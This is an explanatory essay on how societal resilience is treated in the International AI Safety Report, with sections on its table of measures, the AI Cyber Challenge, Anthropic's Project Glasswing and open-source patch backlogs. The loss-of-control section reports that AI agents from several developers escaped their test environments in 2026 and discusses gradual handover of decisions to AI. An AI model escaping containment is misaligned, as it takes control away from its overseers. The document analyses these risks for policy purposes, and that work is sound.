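# Societal resilience in the International AI Safety Report

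## The report series and how resilience entered it

The *International AI Safety Report* is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI for policymakers. General-purpose AI means AI models and systems, such as chatbots and coding agents, that can perform many kinds of tasks. Each edition covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. The governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023, started the series, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the beginning.

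The early editions of the series dealt mainly with what AI developers can do to make their models safer. The February 2026 edition added a section on societal resilience, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define as the capacity of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Examples include offline backups of computer systems and stockpiles of vaccines. These measures require no change to an AI model, and they limit the damage when someone uses a model in an attack, whatever precautions the developer took.

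### Who writes the report

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. A team of over 30 people, under Bengio and the lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, wrote the 2026 edition and had full discretion over its content. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives only technical feedback. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, nominate its members.

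Drafts go first to outside specialists in each subject. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, to senior advisers (including Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu) and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers decide which comments to incorporate. The industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so several of the companies whose safeguards the report assesses also commented on it. That edition lists China but not the United States among its nominating countries, although an official of the US Department of Commerce sat on the 2024 and 2025 panels.

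The report makes no policy recommendations. On resilience, Bengio and colleagues list measures, describe the evidence for them and set out what they call challenges for policymakers, such as deciding whether and how to fund resilience. The inclusion of a measure therefore does not mean that 30 governments, or even the writers, endorse it. The writers do give developers a recommendation in the section on downloadable models, where they say that developers should not release such models without evaluating the risks, but they do not similarly tell governments which resilience measures to adopt.

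### Terms that the report relies on

Training an AI model produces a large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and other people use the model through the developer's app or programming interface.

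The distinction between closed and open-weight models matters because it affects how much control a provider has over model-level safeguards. These are protections built into a model or run by its provider, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, or monitoring how customers use the service. The provider of a closed model can correct a faulty safeguard for every user at once. Users of an open-weight model can remove its refusal training by training it further, and they can run it without a provider monitoring them. Nobody can recall the copies.

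Defence-in-depth is the use of several independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates the idea with infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand washing each fail some of the time but together cut infections substantially. The layers can be inside or outside an AI company. A company practises defence-in-depth when it combines a safety-trained model with input and output filters, and so does a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA in case all of those fail. Much of the change between the 2025 and 2026 editions is more coverage of layers outside AI companies.

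The last term, the "evidence dilemma", originated in the series. It arises because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may choose measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while those who wait may leave society exposed. As an example of how fast a risk can appear, the 2025 report cites AI-assisted academic cheating, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Some resilience measures ease the dilemma because they are useful in any case. Good backups, for example, benefit a hospital even if no AI-assisted attack ever reaches it. Other measures, such as tools for detecting AI-generated images, have little value apart from the problem they address.

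### The editions of 2024 and 2025

The three main texts differ in how they arrange the material on managing risk.

| | Interim report | First full report | Second full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2024 | January 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Summit | Seoul | Paris | India |
| Contributing experts | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Chapter on managing risk | "Technical approaches to mitigate risks" | "Technical approaches to risk management" | "Risk management" |
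| Open-weight models | No section | Section 2.4, in the chapter on risks | Section 3.4, in the chapter on risk management |
| Societal resilience | No section | No section | Section 3.5 |

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, deliberately left out societal resilience. Bengio (2024) stated that it discussed only technical methods on which researchers were making progress, not policy interventions. Its mitigation chapter therefore covers safety engineering, training, monitoring, fairness and privacy. The executive summary mentions society's response as a source of disagreement. Experts differ about risks such as AI-enabled hacking partly because they have different expectations about what steps society will take and how well those steps will work. The writers thus recognised that the size of the risk depends on measures outside the model, even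 though they did not cover such measures.

There was also little literature for them to draw on. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), published in the same month, defined adaptation as reducing the expected harm from advanced AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread, and resilience as the capacity to adapt. Its authors knew informally of several groups working on "AI resilience" but had not yet seen a sustained discussion in print. The closest work they cited, by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, concerned defences against people who misuse AI. The paper sought to extend the idea to unintended harms and to loss of control over AI systems. Kapoor later joined the writing group for the 2025 and 2026 editions.

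The full report of January 2025 contains several ideas that the later section could draw on, but they are scattered. The overview of risk management notes that defence-in-depth would include controls on "the broader ecosystem" as well as on the model, and mentions controls on laboratory equipment and reagents. A long table of risk management methods has a row on incident reporting, the practice of documenting and sharing cases in which AI has caused harm. A discussion of technical tools for detecting AI-generated content ends with a paragraph on media literacy, which describes the evidence as mixed. Elsewhere, the report raises the possibility that people would simply adjust their habits of trust, as they did after image-editing software arrived.

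The most important remark on resilience in the International AI Safety Report 2025 is in its section on open-weight models. The report described a broad consensus that one should judge an open release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other technologies. But it noted that if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass this test while the total risk grows to an unacceptable level. It suggested that improving societal resilience and strengthening defences could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. For example, a model that helps attackers find security flaws in software adds little risk if defenders have already repaired them. A year later, open-weight models and resilience received adjoining sections.

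The 2025 report describes defence-in-depth as suited to accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but generally not sufficient for complex systemic risks, including disruption of the labour market. The 2026 report describes societal resilience as a form of defence-in-depth and applies it to the labour market, among other things, with unemployment insurance and retraining as examples. This may well be right, since retraining is a plausible response to job losses. But it stretches a concept that engineers developed for independent barriers against a single accident, because job losses across an economy are not an accident that one more barrier would have stopped.

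### The Key Updates

An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly. The team finished writing the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared the following month, OpenAI published test results for its o3 model that far exceeded earlier scores in programming and scientific reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note telling readers to consider the risk assessments with those results in mind. Later in 2025, the team began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions. When the first came out on 15 October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for a single yearly report to capture.

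The second Key Update followed on 25 November 2025 and dealt with risk management and technical mitigation. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, an announcement carried by the Australian news agency AAP, said that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks, which set out how a company will handle the dangers of its own models, had more than doubled during 2025. It added that the effectiveness of these frameworks remained uncertain. Ten weeks before the 2026 edition, the series still presented risk management largely as the developers' responsibility, but this uncertainty already pointed towards the reasoning of the later section on resilience.

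### What changed in 2026

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) noted that this was in time to inform discussions at that month's summit in India. The report's chapter on managing risk no longer has the word "technical" in its title. Resilience takes up eight of the chapter's fifty pages, somewhat more than open-weight models and about half as much as the practices companies use to identify and assess risks. Resilience also has a paragraph in the executive summary, the part busy officials are most likely to read.

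That paragraph gives the reason for the addition. Because risk management measures have limitations, Bengio and colleagues write, "they will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents". The preceding paragraphs describe some of these limitations. Users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and the safeguards of open-weight models are easier to remove. It therefore makes sense to prepare for the harmful uses that safeguards don't prevent.

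Section 3.5 adds a second reason for resilience. According to the report, some risks arise only when many people, institutions and other AI systems interact with a model, in ways that no developer controls and that tests before release do not reveal. If failing safeguards were the only concern, better safeguards would gradually make resilience unnecessary. But the second reason would hold even if every safeguard worked. For example, a model that does exactly what its users ask may put some of them out of work, and no refusal training addresses that. This reasoning makes resilience a permanent part of managing AI risk, even though the executive summary presents it chiefly as a response to the limits of other measures.

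The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor in other respects. It concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops the treatment of bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It is intended to complement broader assessments, including that of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The 2025 edition also had a section on market concentration and single points of failure, which described how hospitals or banks that rely on the same few AI systems could all fail at once because of one bug. The 2026 edition drops this section even though it adds one on resilience, and such failures are close to a textbook resilience problem. It does discuss failures that spread from one system to another, but its main example is Hurricane Sandy. After the storm struck New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly,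 but flights remained delayed because staff could not reach work by road or rail.

The evidence in the 2026 edition dates from before December 2025, so its account of particular programmes and funding commitments reflects the situation at that time. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the February edition as the second major instalment of the series on its page *International AI safety report 2026* (last updated 1 June 2026).

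*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research priorities from August, adopts the new section's vocabulary. Its section on incident response and resilience cites the International AI Safety Report for a final pillar of risk management, which is to "identify, resist, absorb, recover, and adapt to emerging AI risks". The statement calls such strategies necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult. Its goals overlap heavily with the 2026 report's: steering AI development towards defensive uses, reporting incidents, improving public understanding of AI and helping institutions recover from disruption. This agreement shows that researchers now regard resilience as part of AI safety, but it is not independent evidence that the measures work, because the statement borrows its framework from the report.

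## How the report defines and sorts resilience measures

Section 3.5 sorts resilience measures by what they do about a shock, such as a cyberattack or an epidemic. Resistance measures are taken beforehand to make the shock less likely or less severe. Absorption measures keep critical functions going while it lasts. Recovery measures help restore normal function afterwards, and adaptation measures change the system to make it less vulnerable to future shocks. Bengio and colleagues draw these four functions from work on disaster policy and critical infrastructure, and note that a single measure may serve several at once.

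The functions describe when a measure takes effect, which can be long after someone puts it in place. A vaccine stockpile counts as a recovery measure, although a government has to buy the vaccines before any outbreak. Most of the measures therefore cost money before the shock, even those that help only afterward.

### The table of measures

The central table of the section crosses the four functions with three groups of risks and adds a row for measures that apply to many risks. In condensed form, it looks like this:

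| | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | Screening of DNA orders and of customers | Contact tracing, quarantine, early detection | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Stronger international biosecurity governance |
| Cyberattacks | Multi-factor authentication, regular vulnerability assessments | Divided networks, automatic shutdown, backup infrastructure | Restoration from offline backups | Incentives for security, incident reporting |
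| Synthetic media, crime and manipulation | Media literacy, disclosure of synthetic content | Real-time detection and labelling | Corrections and notifications | Legal liability |
| Cross-cutting | Public education, third-party audits, simulations | Human-in-the-loop design | Incident response protocols | Insurance, standards |

The table is most useful for finding gaps. A government that screens DNA orders but has no stockpiles could see that it depends on the screening never failing. The table doesn't show how well each measure works, what it costs or who should carry it out, which can range from an organisation's own technicians for multi-factor authentication to legislators and courts for legal liability. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a database of more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks, does classify each measure by who acts and at what stage in the life of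 an AI system, among other things.

The four functions fit the labour market less well than they fit events with a clear beginning and end. The report's examples include training under three of the functions, as public-private training partnerships (absorb), reskilling programmes (recover) and lifelong learning (adapt). These overlap because AI may displace workers gradually over many years, with no clear start or end to the shock. The same course could therefore fit any of the three functions, depending on when one thinks the shock took place.

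### A ransomware attack on a hospital

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays the attacker. An invented case illustrates the table's row on cyberattacks. A criminal group uses a chatbot to write convincing emails to hospital staff, and a nurse types her password into a fake login page.

Multi-factor authentication may stop the attack here, because it requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the nurse's phone. A regular vulnerability assessment may also have found and repaired the flaw the attackers planned to use next. Both are resistance measures. If they fail, the ransomware begins to spread, and the hospital has to absorb the attack. A divided network keeps an infection in the billing office away from intensive care, an automatic shutdown isolates the infected machines, and backup infrastructure keeps critical operations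 running.

To recover, technicians rebuild the lost systems from offline copies that the attackers could not reach, so the hospital does not need to pay the ransom. To adapt, the hospital reports the attack to a qualified body that can pass the lessons on to other hospitals, and a government or insurer may reward hospitals that improve their security. These functions can overlap. Backups are a recovery measure, but they may also deter attacks, since criminals have less to gain from a hospital that can restore its own files.

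None of these measures is specific to AI. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the table's caption that the examples draw on precedents from risks that did not involve AI. This is reasonable for ransomware, because the hospital has to do the same things whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email. But AI may increase the number and speed of attacks, and the precedents are a weaker guide to how the measures would perform then. A national response team that can help two hospitals at a time would be overwhelmed if forty needed it in the same week. The caption is also hard to reconcile with the row on synthetic media, because tools for detecting and labelling AI-generated content have little history apart from AI.

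### Feedback loops and knock-on failures

The report treats building resilience as a repeated process. It illustrates this process with the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a general model of decision-making taken from a 2012 article in a journal on home health care management. People observe conditions, interpret them in light of their circumstances, decide on an intervention and carry it out. They then observe the results and begin again. The hospital could run a drill and find that restoring its files takes four days, but that its pharmacy can manage without them for only one day. It could then decide to restore the pharmacy's files first, change its plan and repeat the drill.

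*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes a similar cycle of assessing the risks, assessing possible responses, then implementing the best ones and measuring their effects. But it defines resilience as the capacity to carry out the cycle, while the report presents its own cycle as a way to develop resilience measures. Under the paper's definition, a country with large stockpiles but no ability to learn from experience would not be very resilient. This definition suits a technology that changes quickly, because measures that work this year may not work next year. It is also harder to apply, because officials can count vaccine doses more easily than they can measure a society's capacity to learn.

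Either version depends on feedback, which is plentiful only for common harms. Hospitals can learn from the fraudulent emails they receive all the time, but nobody can test a measure against a real engineered pandemic. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that developing resilient systems benefits from iteration "while also offering few opportunities for it". They conclude that managing present harms, such as the cyber threats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model, is a way to gain knowledge before greater risks arrive. It is unclear how much of this knowledge would carry over to other risks, since a software company can often distribute a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes much longer.

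The table also gives each group of risks its own row, but real systems depend on each other. The report illustrates this with Hurricane Sandy, after which New York's airports recovered quickly but flights still depended on roads and railways that had not. Similarly, a hospital that restores its files within a day may still have to postpone surgery if its blood supplier is offline.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital example. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American company CrowdStrike disrupted Australia's banks, airlines, police, media and telecommunications, with losses of more than one billion Australian dollars. There was no attacker. Many organisations had adopted CrowdStrike's security software as a resistance measure, and it became a weakness they shared. A country could therefore have good measures in every cell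 of the table and still be vulnerable, because the table does not show what the measures have in common. Bengio and colleagues suggest sharing data between sectors, which would help them anticipate such failures.

### The boundary with model safeguards

The report is inconsistent about whether resilience includes resistance. Section 3.5 includes it, but the glossary defines resilience as the ability to absorb, adapt to and recover from shocks, and the executive summary mentions only absorbing and recovering. The narrower definitions are closer to the term's original meaning. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) explains that ecologists first used the term for a system's ability to absorb change and maintain the relationships between its parts.

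DNA screening and multi-factor authentication count as resilience measures only if the definition includes resistance; otherwise they are prevention. But including resistance leaves the category with no obvious limit, because training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes a shock less likely. The report covers refusal training under technical safeguards, but its table of resilience measures includes third-party audits that identify risks before a model is deployed. Such audits mainly affect what the developer does with the model. One could argue that they also help the rest of society know what to prepare for, but the report does not give this reason for including them.

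*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* draws the boundary more precisely by dividing the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, this use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Measures that affect the first two steps modify capabilities. Adaptation covers only the last three steps, through "avoidance" of the harmful use, "defence" against the initial harm and "remedy" of the impact.

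The paper's example is a criminal who uses AI to write fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. For avoidance, the company makes its employees' contact details harder to find. For defence, it trains staff to recognise such emails and limits how many people can open sensitive files. For remedy, it places false documents on its servers, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files cannot rely on them. In the hospital case, multi-factor authentication would be a defence and offline backups a remedy. A safety audit that leads a developer to change its model would not count as adaptation.

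Staged release, in which a company gradually makes a model available to more people, is an exception even to this boundary. The paper classifies it as a measure that modifies how capabilities spread, but also recommends it for helping society adapt, on the grounds that it gives society more time. The recommendation is sensible, and it indicates why the two kinds of measure are hard to separate, since what a developer does with a model determines how long everyone else has to prepare.

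The 2026 Singapore Consensus is broader than either. The first edition, in 2025, grouped safety research into risk assessment, development and control. The second adds societal resilience as a fourth pillar, on the grounds that growing numbers of incidents show that preventing harm is not enough. The new chapter sorts its material by research problem and covers monitoring of the AI ecosystem, incident response, and infrastructure for AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. It even includes methods for AI companies to identify customers who misuse their models, which is a model-level safeguard.

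These differences affect what counts as evidence of resilience. A study finding that multi-factor authentication prevents account breaches would count under section 3.5's definition but not under the executive summary's, because it would not show that a society can absorb a successful attack or recover from one.

### The missing row for loss of control

The report has a section on loss of control, which it defines as a scenario where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The table of resilience measures has no row for loss of control. The closest entry is human-in-the-loop design, in which a person must approve an AI system's actions. Elsewhere in section 3.5, the report mentions this design as a measure for reliability and control problems.

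The definition makes such a row difficult to complete, because if there is no clear path to regaining control, it is hard to say what would belong under recovery. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* avoids this difficulty by considering a gradual version, in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Avoidance means regulating automation where the stakes are high. Defence includes human oversight, audits of decisions and protection for whistleblowers. As a remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from important roles, much as antitrust agencies intervene against companies. This would help only at an early stage, while the agencies still have the power to act.

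Gandhi and colleagues considered a category for loss of control but left it out because the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity were underdeveloped. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, identifies the same obstacle in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. It argues that officials have to act without a shared understanding of what "loss of control" concretely means, and it proposes classifying loss of control by degree.

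Distinguishing degrees of severity would help, because the less severe cases fit the four functions well. During 2026, AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaped their developers' test environments. People can prepare to contain such an agent, repair the damage and change how they run tests. The omission is therefore a gap in the table, even if nobody can complete the row for the most extreme scenario.

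### Measuring how prepared a society is

The table lists measures without offering a way to tell whether a country has enough of them. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework of Gandhi and colleagues is an attempt to provide one. It has three components. Vulnerability consists of the background conditions that make a society susceptible to harm, such as its reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what it can use in the immediate aftermath of a shock, and adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce risk over the longer term. The user chooses measurable indicators for each component, for cyber risks and for chemical and biological risks. A hospital's offline backups would contribute to coping capacity, for example, and a programme to train more security specialists to adaptive capacity. (Simons and colleagues have since adapted the framework to companies.)

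Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia, with mixed results. Some indicators of the same thing conflict. Australia ranks fifth in the world for healthcare capacity in an international index, but it has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It is also in the top tier of the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of its government entities met the required security practices in 2024. Some indicators are also weak. The framework uses the number of software developers on the website GitHub to estimate the number of security professionals, and one entry on emergency planning is a B minus from the chatbot Claude.

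The main difficulty was that the researchers had not defined an ideal level of resilience or collected comparable data from other countries, so they had no baseline for judging whether Australia's figures were good enough. They gave no overall score and concluded only that the country may be able to improve in four areas, including medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity. This modest result is more specific than anything a reader could derive from the report's table, and it shows which data are missing.

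Bengio and colleagues agree that understanding a society's baseline would help in designing measures. The report illustrates this with a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of 409 people from 57 countries, whose views on how prepared their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure varied widely between regions. The survey averaged about seven respondents per country, which is too few to support conclusions about individual countries.

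More importantly, perceived preparedness is different from actual preparedness. People may feel confident because their country has good defences, or because nobody has noticed the attacks that succeeded. A country that tests its hospitals and power stations rigorously may have more pessimistic experts because they know about the faults. In the Australian data, 70% of businesses reported taking preventive measures against cyber threats, while 15% of government entities met a defined standard. The two figures concern different organisations, but they illustrate the difference between asking people about security and checking it. To learn whether a hospital could survive a ransomware attack, one would need to know how long it takes to restore its systems in a drill.

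Accurate or not, the perceptions in the survey can still help explain where countries invest. Officials who believe they are prepared have little reason to spend more.

### Acting without knowing the probabilities

One argument for resilience is that it requires less foresight than other approaches. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) distinguish risk from uncertainty in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on the OECD's AI policy site on 4 December. Risk assessment relies on estimates of how likely an event is and how severe it would be, and uncertainty arises when people cannot reliably estimate one or both. For example, we may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks without knowing how much more frequent or damaging cyberattacks will become across an economy.

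The article presents the approach of *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers wrote with support from Mila, part of the report's secretariat. The guide proposes that policymakers reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harms spread and preserve the ability to adapt as knowledge improves, as well as predicting probabilities and impacts. Régis and colleagues add that waiting is risky because AI is already entering everyday use. The share of firms in OECD countries that use it rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. Tiedrich was also a senior adviser to the 2026 report, so it is unsurprising that the article agrees with section 3.5.

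A standard way of dividing up risk makes the logic clearer. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, separates risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Analysts often multiply the three:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

If a hospital halves its vulnerability, it halves its risk whatever the size of the threat, so its staff can know the hospital is safer without knowing how large the threat is.

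Reducing vulnerability lowers how much a manager must know about the threat, but the manager still needs some idea of it to judge whether the improvement is worth the money. Suppose an attack would cost the hospital $10 million, and a plan for working without computers would halve this loss at a cost of $100,000 a year. The plan saves $5 million per attack, so it pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above 2% a year. The manager does not have to determine whether the chance is 5% or 30%, which may be impossible. But if it were 0.1%, the money would do more good elsewhere.

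Bengio and colleagues say that targeted measures are difficult to design without a clear understanding of which risks are most likely or consequential. Gandhi and colleagues say their framework has the same limit, because someone has to decide which risks it should cover. Simons and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that resilience suits complicated social problems because it "doesn't depend on enumerating failures" in advance. But in the same paper, they describe resilience as always being resilience to a given threat, and they choose a specific group of risks before they select any indicators.

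Expert opinion offers only limited help with the choice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The experts judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, so a finance ministry could not use that threshold to decide which risk to address first.

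The argument from uncertainty is therefore strongest for measures, such as offline backups, that protect against many causes of the same damage. It is weaker for measures such as stockpiling a drug against one pathogen, which helps little if a different one appears. Some of the most severe harms call for such specific preparations, which can take years, so governments will have to choose some of them based on little more than informed guesses about which threats are coming.

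## Hardening software and critical infrastructure

Many cyberattacks depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. To remove it, someone first has to find the flaw and report it to the program's maintainers. They write a fix, known as a patch, test that it doesn't break anything else, and distribute it. Every organisation that runs the program then has to install it. A machine stays exposed until the patch is installed, so its operators also need ways to limit the damage in the meantime.

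AI has greatly accelerated the search for software flaws and helps programmers write patches. People still do much of the checking, and some equipment is so hard to update that installing a patch can take years. The 2026 report draws on evidence from 2025 and earlier. In April 2026, two months after the report came out, Anthropic began giving selected defenders a model that found flaws much faster than their existing methods.

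### The AI Cyber Challenge

The report's most detailed evidence on finding and fixing flaws comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Forty-two teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Most of the finalists' systems combined language models with conventional software-testing tools. The systems ran for about 143 hours, during which the teams could not intervene. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for access to language models.

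The organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, imitating historical ones, so that the models could not recall the answers from their training data. A patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two. Last-minute submissions earned half as many. A patch counted only if it removed the flaw and kept the program working. The organisers checked each patch against every team's proofs of the flaw, so superficial fixes were less likely to pass.

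According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. On average, the teams submitted a patch in 45 minutes and spent about $152 per task.

The 2026 report gives a different figure, 77% of the planted flaws, and attributes it to one AI system, but this was the combined result of all seven systems. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, slides hosted by second-place Trail of Bits, shows the original calculation of 54 flaws out of 70. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, which raised the share to 86%. The report's summary adds that the agent ranked in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams. That ranking cannot come from the AI Cyber Challenge, which had 42 teams and only automated systems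 in its final, so the summary appears to have merged two competitions.

The error overstates what a single system could do in 2025. It matters less for defenders because they can run several systems on the same code, and DARPA announced that all seven systems would become open source.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced 11 patches for them. All 11 were for Java programs, and none were for the six real flaws in C, an older language that underlies most operating systems and much industrial equipment. These numbers are small, but they are a reason for caution about the software that infrastructure depends on most. The contest also left out the slowest steps in fixing a flaw, such as convincing a busy maintainer that it is real and waiting for a hospital to install the patch.

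Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, provides evidence from outside a contest. Bengio and colleagues report that it found a critical flaw in a widely used database engine and, in 2025, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. In the second case, Google's analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a flaw in the database software SQLite, and Big Sleep helped locate it in time for a fix. This is an ideal outcome for defenders, but it is one case, described by the company that built the agent, and it depended on a warning from human analysts.

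### Early access for defenders

A model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so one response is to give defenders access first. *Operation Patchlight*, published in 2025 by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes using advanced AI to give defenders an advantage. The report mentions that governments could bring AI companies together and encourage them to offer early, discounted access for work on resilience.

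Anthropic did something close to this on its own initiative. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public because the safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. OpenAI has run Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted defenders, since February 2026.

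Defenders soon had far more flaws to repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Some of the results were:

- Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.
- Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.
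- The maintainers of wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, patched a flaw that could have let criminals pass off a fake website as a bank's.

*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic said that over 33,000 of its verified flaws, including some from its own scans of open-source software, had so far been rated high or critical.

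Outsiders cannot check most of these numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was asking for trust instead of releasing details, that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and that other models were just as good at finding them. Anthropic withholds details because of a software industry convention. Finders usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, so that users have time to update. As a result, the evidence for a defensive programme arrives months after the claims. Mozilla's figure is more credible than the totals because Firefox is open source and its fixes are public.

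Restricting access can also limit defenders. In October, Anthropic divided its programme for vetted professionals into three tiers. The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 cybersecurity tasks, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for users outside the programme and 46 for users in the basic defensive tier. They blocked none for users in the next tier, who may also carry out authorised test attacks, and the model completed 34. A hospital's security staff in the basic tier could therefore find that the model refuses some of the tests they want to run on their own network. The arrangement is a model-level safeguard that also serves resilience, because the filter that blocks outsiders also determines how much help defenders receive.

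### The queue for patches

Anthropic itself also used its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and it publishes a running count of the results. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the count in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a mailing list for security specialists, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
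|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers, many of them volunteers, patched over 500 flaws in these five months, but the number of flaws without a known patch tripled. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's May update, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Comparing those two weeks with the 45 minutes in the AI Cyber Challenge gives a rough idea of how much time goes into work other than writing the first version of a patch.

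Checking the reports is another bottleneck. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026). Anthropic responded to the bottleneck in October by letting maintainers opt in to receiving unreviewed reports (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026). This removes a delay for well-staffed projects, but in other projects it shifts the checking to the maintainers with the least time for it.

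This can involve a lot of checking, as it has for curl, a program that many other programs use to transfer data. The security company VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) concludes that the programme is a failure, noting that Anthropic's own ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed.

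That conclusion goes too far. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the two sets of figures and found that the 217 are a subset of the 629 flaws that maintainers have patched. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and that the public count omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products. But he agrees that maintainers carry the burden. In one analysis he cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If nearly every flaw is rated urgent, volunteers with little time cannot tell which to fix first.

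The 12% in the table does not measure the share of real flaws that people have repaired, because some reports are wrong and some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. The ledger also lists 1,654 duplicates. These waste maintainers' time, but they also suggest that different people searching the same code tend to find the same flaws. If so, attackers who search it will find many of them as well.

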